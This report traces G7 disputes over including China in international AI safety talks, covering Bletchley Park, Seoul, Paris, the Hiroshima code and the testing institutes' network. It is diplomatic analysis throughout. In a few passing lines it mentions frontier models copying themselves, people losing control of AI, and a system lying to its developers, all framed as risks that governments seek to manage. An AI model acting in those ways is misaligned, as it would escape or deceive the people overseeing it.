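# Disagreements among G7 members over including China in AI safety discussions

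## The G7, the AI safety forums and what including China can mean

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its leaders meet every year, and the European Union also attends. Since 2023, its members have disagreed over whether China should take part in international talks on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom and France have argued for including China, while Japan has preferred that democracies agree among themselves first. The United States now rejects global regulation of AI while talking to China directly.

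China matters to these talks because it is a major AI power. A United Nations scientific panel estimated in 2026 that the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). That leaves about 10 percent for all other countries, including the other six G7 members.

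### The G7 and its membership rule

The G7 is not based on a treaty. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), it has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. The presidency passes to a different country each year (France in 2026, the United States in 2027). The presiding country hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings, supplies the resources and decides which outsiders to invite. The leaders' agreements are political promises, and in both 2025 and 2026 they failed to produce a joint final communiqué.

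The G7 also has no formal criteria for membership. *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, notes this but adds that every member is a wealthy democracy. An Associated Press report in Newsday in June 2026 described an unwritten rule that only democracies can join. The report traced the rule to the first summit, which six countries held at Rambouillet, near Paris, in November 1975. (Canada joined the following year.) In the G7's *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975), each leader claimed responsibility for an "open, democratic society, dedicated to individual liberty and social advancement". Although the group reserved membership for democracies from the beginning, its leaders also promised dialogue with all countries across differences in "political and social systems" and looked forward to more trade with the socialist states.

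The G7 made one exception for Russia, which joined in 1998. President Bill Clinton hoped that membership would draw Boris Yeltsin closer to the West, but the other members excluded Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. John Kirton, a G7 specialist at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that the experience convinced other leaders never again to admit a "less than fully democratic power". But President Donald Trump has called Russia's exclusion a very big mistake, and when a journalist asked him in 2025 about adding China, he said it was not a bad idea.

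The AI dispute is mostly about whether to give China a seat in other forums that G7 governments host or belong to, which have looser rules than the G7.

### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. Many policy papers use "advanced AI" to mean nearly the same thing. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) defines advanced AI as specialised or general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most powerful ones. Thirty researchers, some of them at Chinese institutions, wrote the memo.

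Governments worry chiefly that people will misuse such models or lose control of them. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants found both dangers particularly pressing, along with the possibility of sudden leaps in capability. More detail stands in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a set of voluntary guidelines from 2023:

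- Models can lower the barriers to making or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including for groups that are not states.
- Models can help attackers find and exploit flaws in software. The code adds that the same skill has defensive uses, which is one reason why governments cannot simply ask companies to remove it.
- Models might copy themselves or train other models. This is the code's nearest approach to the loss of human control.
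- A single event might set off a chain reaction that harms an entire city or field of activity.

The code also covers bias, privacy, disinformation and threats to democratic values, and at Bletchley some participants suggested that such risks were just as urgent. The risks a forum covers affect who can belong to it. Beijing can accept a text about biological weapons or cyberattack far more easily than one with an instruction to developers not to undermine democratic values, as in the Hiroshima code.

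### The forums

The G7's own work on the subject is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the leaders launched at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). They welcomed a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct in the G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023) on 30 October, two days before Britain opened its summit at Bletchley Park.

The code sets out eleven actions that developers, not states, should take. These include testing models before release, publishing what the models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and guarding model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work) against theft. The G7 turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies, to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*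 opened on 7 February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round, in which organisations described their own practices. The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May, with pledges from more than 50 organisations. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI, many small firms and a preparatory school, but none of China's leading developers.

Other governments can support the process by joining a voluntary Friends Group. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the group has 66 member countries and regions. Interest among G7 leaders has been less steady. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts from the June 2026 summit in Évian, France, did not mention the process.

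The AI summit series is separate from the G7, although G7 members hosted two of the first four meetings and Britain was also a partner in the Seoul summit.

| Summit | Host | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 |
| Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 |
| Paris | France | 10–11 February 2025 |
| New Delhi | India | 16–20 February 2026 |
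| Geneva | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates | 21–22 June 2027 |
| To follow | United Arab Emirates | 2028 |

In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, described the AI summit series as "the central venue for international collaboration" on governing AI. The next summit will cover both the opportunities of AI and its safe use, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The Emirati magazine Al Jundi reported the plans for the 2028 summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relies on informal structures, an improvised secretariat and host-driven agendas. The question of China's role can therefore come up again with every host.

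Technical work on testing goes on in a smaller group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government institutes that test AI models formed in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the Network has since completed its first joint guidance, on matters such as how to choose benchmarks and how to draw out a model's full abilities in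 testing.

The United Nations has two newer bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with all 193 member states, so China did not need an invitation. The Panel's 40 members supply the Dialogue with evidence. The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise the evidence. China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

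These bodies differ in which states they are meant to include. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts values-gated clubs, which a state joins because it already shares certain commitments, with bodies open to any state. The study scores breadth of membership from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. The International Network gets 0.25, the Bletchley summit, to which Britain invited China but not every state, gets 0.60, and WAICO, as proposed, gets 1. These scores depend on the coder's judgement, and the Network reaches well beyond the G7's circle, with members including Kenya and Singapore. Even so, the scores show why the summits became the place where G7 governments argue about China, since the Network's members had settled on a group without China and China already had a seat at the UN.

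### Degrees of participation

"Including China" can mean at least six things, listed here roughly in order of how much they ask of both sides.

- Consulting China means hearing its views without giving it a seat. France did not invite Beijing to the Évian summit, but President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting with China's vice premier, with trade as the pressing matter, as CFR relates.
- Inviting China gives it a place at one meeting and no claim to the next. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part at Évian as guests of this kind. Britain's invitation to China for Bletchley set off the first open quarrel on the subject among G7 members.
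- Admitting China to some sessions or texts but not others is partial inclusion. Velasco and colleagues propose a division for the summits that could work this way: a core track on governing advanced AI and a wider track on its public benefits. Their suggested criteria for the core track include national AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and a regulatory framework. Democracy is not on that list, so China would have a strong claim to the inner room.
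- Signing a text is a separate step from attending. China, the United States and Britain all backed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but only China among those three endorsed the Paris statement of 2025, as *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. A missing signature is common enough in any case. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international texts on AI safety.
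- Joining technical testing means comparing methods and results, and perhaps examining models before their release. At Bletchley every country attending agreed to the declaration on the first day. On the second, only "a number of countries", together with the companies, agreed to government-led testing of new models.
- Being bound by rules would oblige China to impose limits on its own developers, and the G7 countries to do the same. The Hiroshima code is voluntary. According to the UK government, several participants at Bletchley thought that such commitments would need a legal footing in due course.

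A country can take part in some steps and not others. The United States attended the Paris summit but did not sign the statement, and a state could adopt rules it did not help draft.

Two G7 governments could both truthfully say that they favour including China and still disagree about sharing test results with it. Suppose both want China at a summit on cyberattacks that use AI, and both want it to sign a declaration calling such attacks a common danger. The host then proposes that testing institutes, including China's, compare results on how well the newest models find flaws in widely used software. One government is in favour because Chinese testers could report on Chinese models that its own institute knows little about. The other refuses because a rival might learn from detailed results which attacks work. Such sharing is delicate even among the Network's present members. AISI notes that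 Canada's institute argues for openness about testing but would hold back sensitive cyber and weapons datasets.

A government can also include China in one forum and leave it out of another. Britain brought China to the Bletchley summit and now coordinates a testing network without it. A country that cannot join the testing may see less reason to attend the summits. The 2025 memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network's work, China might feel excluded and participate less, and the summits would lose legitimacy.

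## The 2023 dispute over inviting China to Bletchley Park

### The announcement and the allies' objections

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 during a visit to Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, did not suggest that China might attend. Sunak planned to stress to the Americans the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" in building a framework for safe AI, and he promised that Britain would "stand together with our allies to lead the way". The summit would build on discussions in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, none of which included China. The release also ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China.

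Downing Street told reporters that the summit was an opportunity for "like-minded countries" to come together. Diplomats use the phrase for states, mostly democracies and allies, that share political values and security interests. When a journalist asked whether this meant an alliance against China and Russia, Sunak's spokesman said no, according to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*. He said the aim was to understand the technology and see "how globally we can come up with ways to address that". A meeting of like-minded countries would exclude China, but a global response to AI risks would be hard to organise without it.

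By August British officials were debating the guest list among themselves, according to an anonymous source in Asia Business Daily's *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?*. The newspaper expected allies to oppose sharing information about AI with China, but thought China would be difficult to exclude because Britain wanted a multilateral summit. It also reported that the agenda might include monitoring who buys AI chips from companies such as Nvidia. That would have been awkward to discuss with Chinese officials, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

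In late August, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Britain and Japan disagreed over inviting China. According to Global Times' *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), Britain was keen to invite China, but the Japanese government had told London that it would not support an invitation. Japan thought it too early to include China in top-level discussions before the G7 had reached some consensus of its own. Nikkei also mentioned proposals for separate meetings on AI, including one limited to G7 leaders.

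Japan reportedly objected to the timing of China's inclusion. In August, the G7 leaders had not yet agreed on the code of conduct for the Hiroshima AI Process, which had begun under Japan's presidency. If China had joined the top-level talks then, the G7 governments would have been negotiating with Beijing while still settling their own position. The objection left open whether Japan would accept China's presence once the G7 had agreed on the code.

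Cui Hongjian, of the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, offered a less flattering explanation, telling Global Times that Japan wanted to be the only Asian country discussing the subject. Japan is the G7's only Asian member, so a meeting limited to G7 leaders would have had that effect. But Cui gave no evidence that this was Japan's aim, and Japan had a more obvious interest in protecting a process it had started and hoped to lead.

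Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had good reason to emphasize a split within the G7, but the story came from a Japanese newspaper that cited government sources in both Tokyo and London. It is therefore fairly good evidence that Japan objected, but weaker evidence of how strongly, or of who suggested the separate meetings.

The evidence about the United States and the European Union is thinner. POLITICO reported that both had resisted China's involvement, along with Japan. *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a summary by the news aggregator Sumability, said that Britain was determined to hold a broad summit but needed to involve China without upsetting its allies, so it might limit China to policy discussions and keep it away from the main diplomatic events. Air Street Press, an investment firm's newsletter, relayed the same news that China would probably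 be present "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines, over the objections of the EU, the United States and Japan.

No named official states an objection in any of these accounts, though they do give a reason and an alternative for Japan. For Washington and Brussels, they report only resistance. The two may have opposed any Chinese presence, or only Chinese participation in the sensitive sessions, which would fit better with what they did in November. The accounts attribute no separate position to Canada, France, Germany or Italy, so it would be wrong to describe Britain as alone against the other six members.

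### Opposition in Britain and the invitation

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, visited Beijing on 30 August and said that isolating China would be a mistake. Less than two weeks later, the British press revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* reported that some Conservative members of parliament demanded that the government formally categorise China as a "threat". Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

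On 17 September, before Britain had confirmed any invitation, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published an editorial headlined *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). The newspaper blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the improvement in relations that Cleverly's visit had begun. Britain thus faced pressure both from critics at home who wanted China kept out and from the Chinese state press, which objected to the partial inclusion that POLITICO's report had foreshadowed.

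Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quoted him as saying that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in ...". He also said Britain's approach to China was to protect its institutions and infrastructure, align with partners and engage where this served the national interest. If the reports about Japan, the United States and the EU were right, aligning with partners was the difficult part.

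The invitation was consistent with Britain's general policy on China. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, pointed out that the government's foreign policy review earlier that year had left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations" with Beijing, depending on the choices China made. On the day of Cleverly's statement, the technology department received a written parliamentary question about how it had assessed the invitation's effect on national security. The minister Paul Scully replied four weeks later. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2023), opened with Cleverly's formula almost word for word.

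A few days after Cleverly's announcement, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times at the United Nations General Assembly that Britain was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation. The newspaper noted that the government had first described the summit as including only "like-minded countries". Dowden said he was clear about the national security implications of China but did not believe in "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China".

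Conservatives were divided over inviting China. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, had called for China's inclusion and compared AI with nuclear power, where he thought rules needed "total buy-in from the start". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, was the best-known opponent. In the last week of October, days before the summit, she wrote to Sunak and asked him to withdraw the invitation.

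Liz Truss was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. In her letter, she objected that the Chinese state had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". According to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. Her objection would hold for as long as China had the same government, whereas the one that Nikkei attributed to Japan would lapse once the G7 had agreed its own line.

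Sunak refused, saying there could be "no serious strategy" for the risks of AI without one of the world's leaders in the technology, The Independent reported. Beijing had accepted the invitation by then, but Dowden told the BBC on 26 October that ministers would "wait and see who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. When asked the same day, Sunak could not promise with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come.

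### Two days, two kinds of meeting

Britain dealt with the competing demands by giving the two days different guest lists. It held broad discussions on 1 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) listed two simultaneous meetings for 2 November. Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, would reconvene her international counterparts to agree next steps.

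| Part of the summit | Participants | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions and Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU, with companies, researchers and civil society | Spoke and signed |
| Donelan's meeting, 2 November | Ministers and other international counterparts | Probably attended |
| Sunak's sessions, 2 November | "Like-minded" governments, the UN and leading companies | Not on Britain's list |
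| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | Not a party |

On the summit's first day, China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the same stage as the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Raimondo said that countries "can and must search for global solutions to global problems" even while they compete, and Wu called for collaboration against the unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Alibaba and Tencent also took part, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), and the Chinese Academy of Sciences was on Britain's list of confirmed research organisations.

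China then joined the United States, the EU and 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to take a common approach to identifying the risks of AI and ways to reduce them, and to work together on the scientific evidence. The declaration did not commit any government to test a model, restrict a developer or disclose a result.

On 1 November, before the summit's second day, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to attend them. In June, the same phrase had been used to describe the whole summit.

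Sunak's first session covered international priorities for the next five years. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed participants from the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining online. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, took part from his office in Tokyo. The companies developing the most advanced models joined for the second session.

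Wu did not appear at any public event that day, or in the official handshakes and group photograph. Sunak did not directly answer a journalist who asked why he had excluded China from the final day. The next day, Wu's ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported this and said that the British government had refused to comment on individual countries. When Reuters asked why Wu had been absent from the public events, the ministry referred it to the British.

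It is not certain which meeting Wu attended. Reuters described it as the leaders' meeting, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* likewise placed him in closed-door meetings of government leaders. But his ministry described it as a ministerial meeting, and Donelan was holding one at the same time as Sunak's leaders' meeting. Wu's rank of vice-minister also fits Donelan's meeting better than Sunak's, which included the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. Reuters suggested that Wu's junior rank might explain his absence from the public events.

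The chair's summary of the summit supports this reading. According to the UK government, the countries attending agreed on 2 November to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and digital ministers committed to working on it together. If Wu was with those ministers, China attended the inclusive part of the second day but not the discussion of testing. Britain declined to explain this, though a sentence would have been enough, and so let the arrangement look like a snub to some observers and a hidden concession to others.

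### The testing agreement without China

The smaller group produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on how governments and developers would test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. The governments were those of the seven G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, along with the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit but were not part of this group.

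The participants agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment for harmful capabilities in critical areas such as national security. Governments recognised their growing role in ensuring external testing of models developed in their countries. They planned to develop common methods, exchange staff and, in due course, write shared standards. They would also share results with other countries where a company planned to deploy the model, but only if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

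The statement qualified these plans with phrases such as "depending on their circumstances", but they went further than the declaration China had signed the day before. The declaration gave its signatories no access to testing, through which a government may learn how a model fails, how it could be misused and how other governments investigate these risks.

The text did not mention China, but referred to working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, so only the condition about interests could exclude it. The participants also said they would look to expand their cooperation to further countries, which allowed the group to add members but did not require it to admit any particular country.

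Of the 28 countries at the summit, 18 had no part in the testing statement. They included China, but also Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland, so being a democracy was clearly not enough to be included. Sunak had wanted a small group, and it would probably have been small even if China had not attended the summit. The format allowed him to leave China out without drawing up a rule to exclude it.

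It is unclear why China did not join the testing agreement, but it seems more likely that Britain never asked than that China refused. Dowden had spoken of separate sessions for like-minded countries before the statement existed, and the statement came from a session to which Britain had not publicly invited China. However, China's technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal, which could suggest that China had received an offer.

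The division continued after the summit. All of the ten countries that backed the testing statement except Germany and Italy joined the International Network as individual members when it formed a year later, while China remained outside it.

### What each side could claim

Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China and others had said he would never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he told reporters. China had signed. Whatever the allies had said in private during the summer, every G7 government took part despite China's presence. The United States sent its vice-president, and Japan was represented on both days.

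Outside observers mostly judged Sunak favourably. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited British officials with a "major diplomatic breakthrough", though he added that they had not come close to solving every policy problem. Matthew Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, thought that the prime minister had withstood the controversy over China's attendance, helped by Elon Musk, who called Chinese involvement "essential". In the chair's summary, the British government wrote that many participants saw a need to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with countries whose interests differed from their own. Britain had made the same argument for inviting China, and it now had support from other countries, though the summary did not say that all participants agreed.

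Japan did not get its way on the guest list, and G7 leaders did not hold a separate summit in place of Britain's. But Japan had reportedly set the condition that the G7 should agree first, and G7 leaders endorsed the Hiroshima code two days before Britain's summit opened. The timing may owe more to the G7's own timetable than to Japanese pressure on Britain, but Japan could still say that the G7 democracies had agreed on their text before meeting with China.

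Japan also used the summit to promote that text. Komori Takuo, the parliamentary vice-minister it sent to the ministerial sessions, held side meetings with Britain, Italy, the United States and Australia on subjects including the next steps in the Hiroshima process. According to the chair's summary, participants expected the Hiroshima principles and code to set a baseline for leading developers. This was useful to Japan, but Britain wrote the summary and no country signed it, so it does not show that China accepted the G7's code as a standard. Afterwards, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed China among the participants without comment.

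If the POLITICO report was accurate, the United States and the EU had reason to be satisfied as well. China had stayed out of the testing agreement and the photographs, and the Biden administration had been able to support a general declaration alongside a Chinese official without promising to share anything with him. In TIME's *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, Henshall (2023) judged China's involvement significant but thought it remained unclear whether the United States and China would cooperate.

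China did not get the full participation that China Daily had demanded, but it shared the opening stage and signed the summit declaration alongside the United States and the EU. The chair's summary included China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals published in October, among the international efforts that participants had raised. It also listed China's domestic rules alongside those of Britain, the EU and the United States. Beijing evidently wanted to be seen at the second day too, since its ministry announced Wu's attendance when the hosts would not.

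Truss could point out that the government had kept China away from the most sensitive work, which was hard to explain unless ministers shared some of her distrust. The Bletchley summit did not test her prediction that China would break its word, because the declaration set no limit on AI development that China could have violated.

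## The case for having China in the room from the start

British ministers defended their invitation to China in 2023 by arguing that AI risks cross borders and that China is one of the few countries whose developers could create them. They also argued, more loosely, that rules written without China will not bind it. A fourth argument, which comes more from outside analysts, is that governments that may need to reach Beijing in an emergency should start talking to it before one happens.

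### The argument

Sunak (2023) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, six days before the summit. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help terrorists and criminals. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, people could lose control of it completely. Britain could not deal with these risks alone, he said, because "AI does not respect borders". A government can regulate companies on its own territory, but it cannot stop someone abroad from using a foreign model to design a virus. Scully made the same point in a written answer on the invitation and national security, published by the UK Parliament, calling the risks "inherently international in nature".

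Shared danger also gives rivals a reason to cooperate without trusting each other. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that no government wants an AI model from any country to make it easy for a terrorist to produce a bioweapon, or wants a powerful system that lies to its developers. Singer considered these among the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests had come to match.

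The less certain step in the argument in 2023 was the claim that China was strong in AI. Cleverly called China one of the leading nations in the field, but *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, put Chinese language models two to three years behind American ones. On that estimate, the models that worried Sunak were nearly all American, and Britain could have reached their developers without involving Beijing. The case for inviting China therefore depended partly on a forecast that it would catch up. The best Chinese models are now months behind, so this step is stronger today than when ministers first relied on it.

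Viscount Camrose, then Britain's AI minister, came closest to stating the third step. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, he rejected the idea of China using one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world using another. "That would not be safe," he said. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that China has no duty to follow rules it never accepted. If the G7 countries restrain their own developers while Chinese developers continue unrestrained, the danger remains and the G7 countries fall behind.

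Attending talks does not bind China, and Truss's complaint that Beijing would not keep its word applies equally to rules that China helps to write. Sunak claimed only that a serious strategy required "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

Japan reportedly wanted to invite China only after the democracies had agreed. Sunak's case for inviting it from the start was that countries did not yet have a shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together without one. He wanted an international statement on the risks, followed by a scientific report from a "truly global expert panel" modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. After the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that every country present had committed to nominate experts. China's government will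 find it harder to dismiss a description of the risks as a Western invention if its own scientists helped write it than if the G7 had settled it first and then asked China to accept it. This argument is probably the best reply to Japan, because it does not depend on China being trustworthy.

A more practical argument is that governments need working contacts with China in an emergency. Singer described a joint statement by leading Western and Chinese scientists, who wanted governments to agree on how to bring their AI safety authorities together and on a minimum set of preparations. If a Chinese developer discovered that criminals had stolen one of its models and were using it against power grids in several countries, officials in Beijing would need to know whom to call in London and Tokyo, and the people answering would need some reason to believe them. One summit does very little to meet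 these needs, so the argument supports regular contact between the same officials, which is more than Britain offered in 2023.

### Protect, align and engage

Britain set out its general policy on China before its AI summit. In *Our position on China*, a speech at Mansion House in April 2023, Cleverly (2023) described the three pillars (protecting, aligning and engaging) that he repeated when he confirmed China's invitation to the summit. When these conflicted, he said, "we will always put our national security first". He did not mention AI, but he said that no significant global problem, from climate change to nuclear proliferation, could be solved without China. He said it would be wrong to isolate China, even though doing so would be clear, easy and perhaps satisfying.

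Cleverly also offered evidence that engagement works. In 2017, British research helped convince China's agriculture ministry to restrict colistin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, and sales fell by 90 percent. Britain was also a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which is based in Beijing and has China as its biggest shareholder. He credited Britain's founding membership with keeping the bank from becoming a political tool, and noted that the bank froze all its projects in Russia within a week of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

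Both cases were easier than AI. Drug-resistant infections harm Chinese patients too, and giving up a feed additive did not weaken China relative to the United States. Limits on frontier models would affect a technology that, as Singer wrote, Beijing, London and Washington all see as a cornerstone of national power. The bank is the closer parallel because Britain gained its influence there by joining at the start, but Cleverly did not show that this influence led to the freeze.

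The first two pillars limited what Britain offered China. Camrose told City A.M. that the summit would not discuss advances in the technology itself, "which we would not want to share with anybody but our allies". Singer supported the invitation but also wanted Britain to check any technical exchange in case it improved Chinese capabilities. He thought China's requirement that AI-generated content reflect "core socialist values" was incompatible with British freedom of expression.

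This version of the case for engagement supports discussing dangers with China while keeping capabilities from it, but the two are hard to separate. Within days of Camrose's warning against separate safety methods, Britain and other like-minded governments agreed to develop common testing methods without China. Britain could reply that test results are themselves sensitive. But if China is absent from this work, it will develop its own methods, and the result will be much like the divided world that Camrose called unsafe. As a partial remedy, Singer proposed that governments fund independent research into ways for countries to check developers' safety claims without spreading the technology.

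### South Korea's summit

When South Korea, an American ally outside the G7, hosted the second summit, it included China in only part of the program, as Britain had at Bletchley. Leaders met online without China on the first day and adopted the Seoul Declaration. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting on the second day but did not sign the ministers' statement.

South Korea backed the 2023 testing statement and joined the International Network, neither of which includes China, and later signed the Paris statement alongside China. This shows that it accepted partial inclusion, but is weaker evidence that it sought China's inclusion as actively as Britain did. With Britain as co-host, keeping the existing format was also the easy choice.

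### France and the Paris summit

France brought China in earlier than Britain had. When President Xi Jinping visited France in May 2024, he and Macron issued a joint declaration on AI. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) reported that China was willing to take part in the 2025 summit "and related preparatory work". This was nine months before the summit, whereas Britain had confirmed China's invitation only six weeks before Bletchley.

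The French reasons resembled the British ones. In the declaration, the two presidents recognised that the opportunities and risks of AI are "global in nature", according to China Daily, and wanted stronger international cooperation for the sake of security, stability and fundamental rights. They also agreed this cooperation would rely on work at the United Nations, where China already has a seat. France placed its summit within a wider effort that included help for developing countries, whereas Britain had built its summit around a small number of AI powers.

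China sent a more senior delegate to Paris than it had to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau, came as Xi's special representative and met Macron on 10 February 2025, according to China's State Council (2025). Participants came from more than 100 countries. The official text from the AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and five of the seven G7 members, including Japan, signed.

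| Text | China | Britain | United States | Other five G7 members | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The signatories set priorities such as wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet". They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. On safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no tests or limits for frontier models. They also acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process among existing international efforts. By signing, China recognised the G7's work but did not commit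 to adopting its code.

### Why Britain did not sign

Britain, which had insisted on China's presence in 2023, refused to sign the Paris statement. The United States also refused, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech there to attack heavy regulation. A British government spokesperson, quoted in BBC News' *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US."

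None of the reasons the government gave concerned China. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that Britain worked closely with the French throughout the negotiations but could not reach agreement on every part of the text. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce.

Observers disagreed about the real reason for Britain's refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told BBC News that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government objected to. The head of UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* offered a more generous reading, suggesting that Britain might be defending the safety agenda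 it had begun at Bletchley.

The text partly supports the British complaint, since it contains little about frontier risks and nothing specific about national security. But a government worried about weak language could have signed and stated its concerns, and refusing on the same day as the United States was bound to look coordinated. American influence is plausible but unproven, and either way Britain had not changed its mind about holding talks with China.

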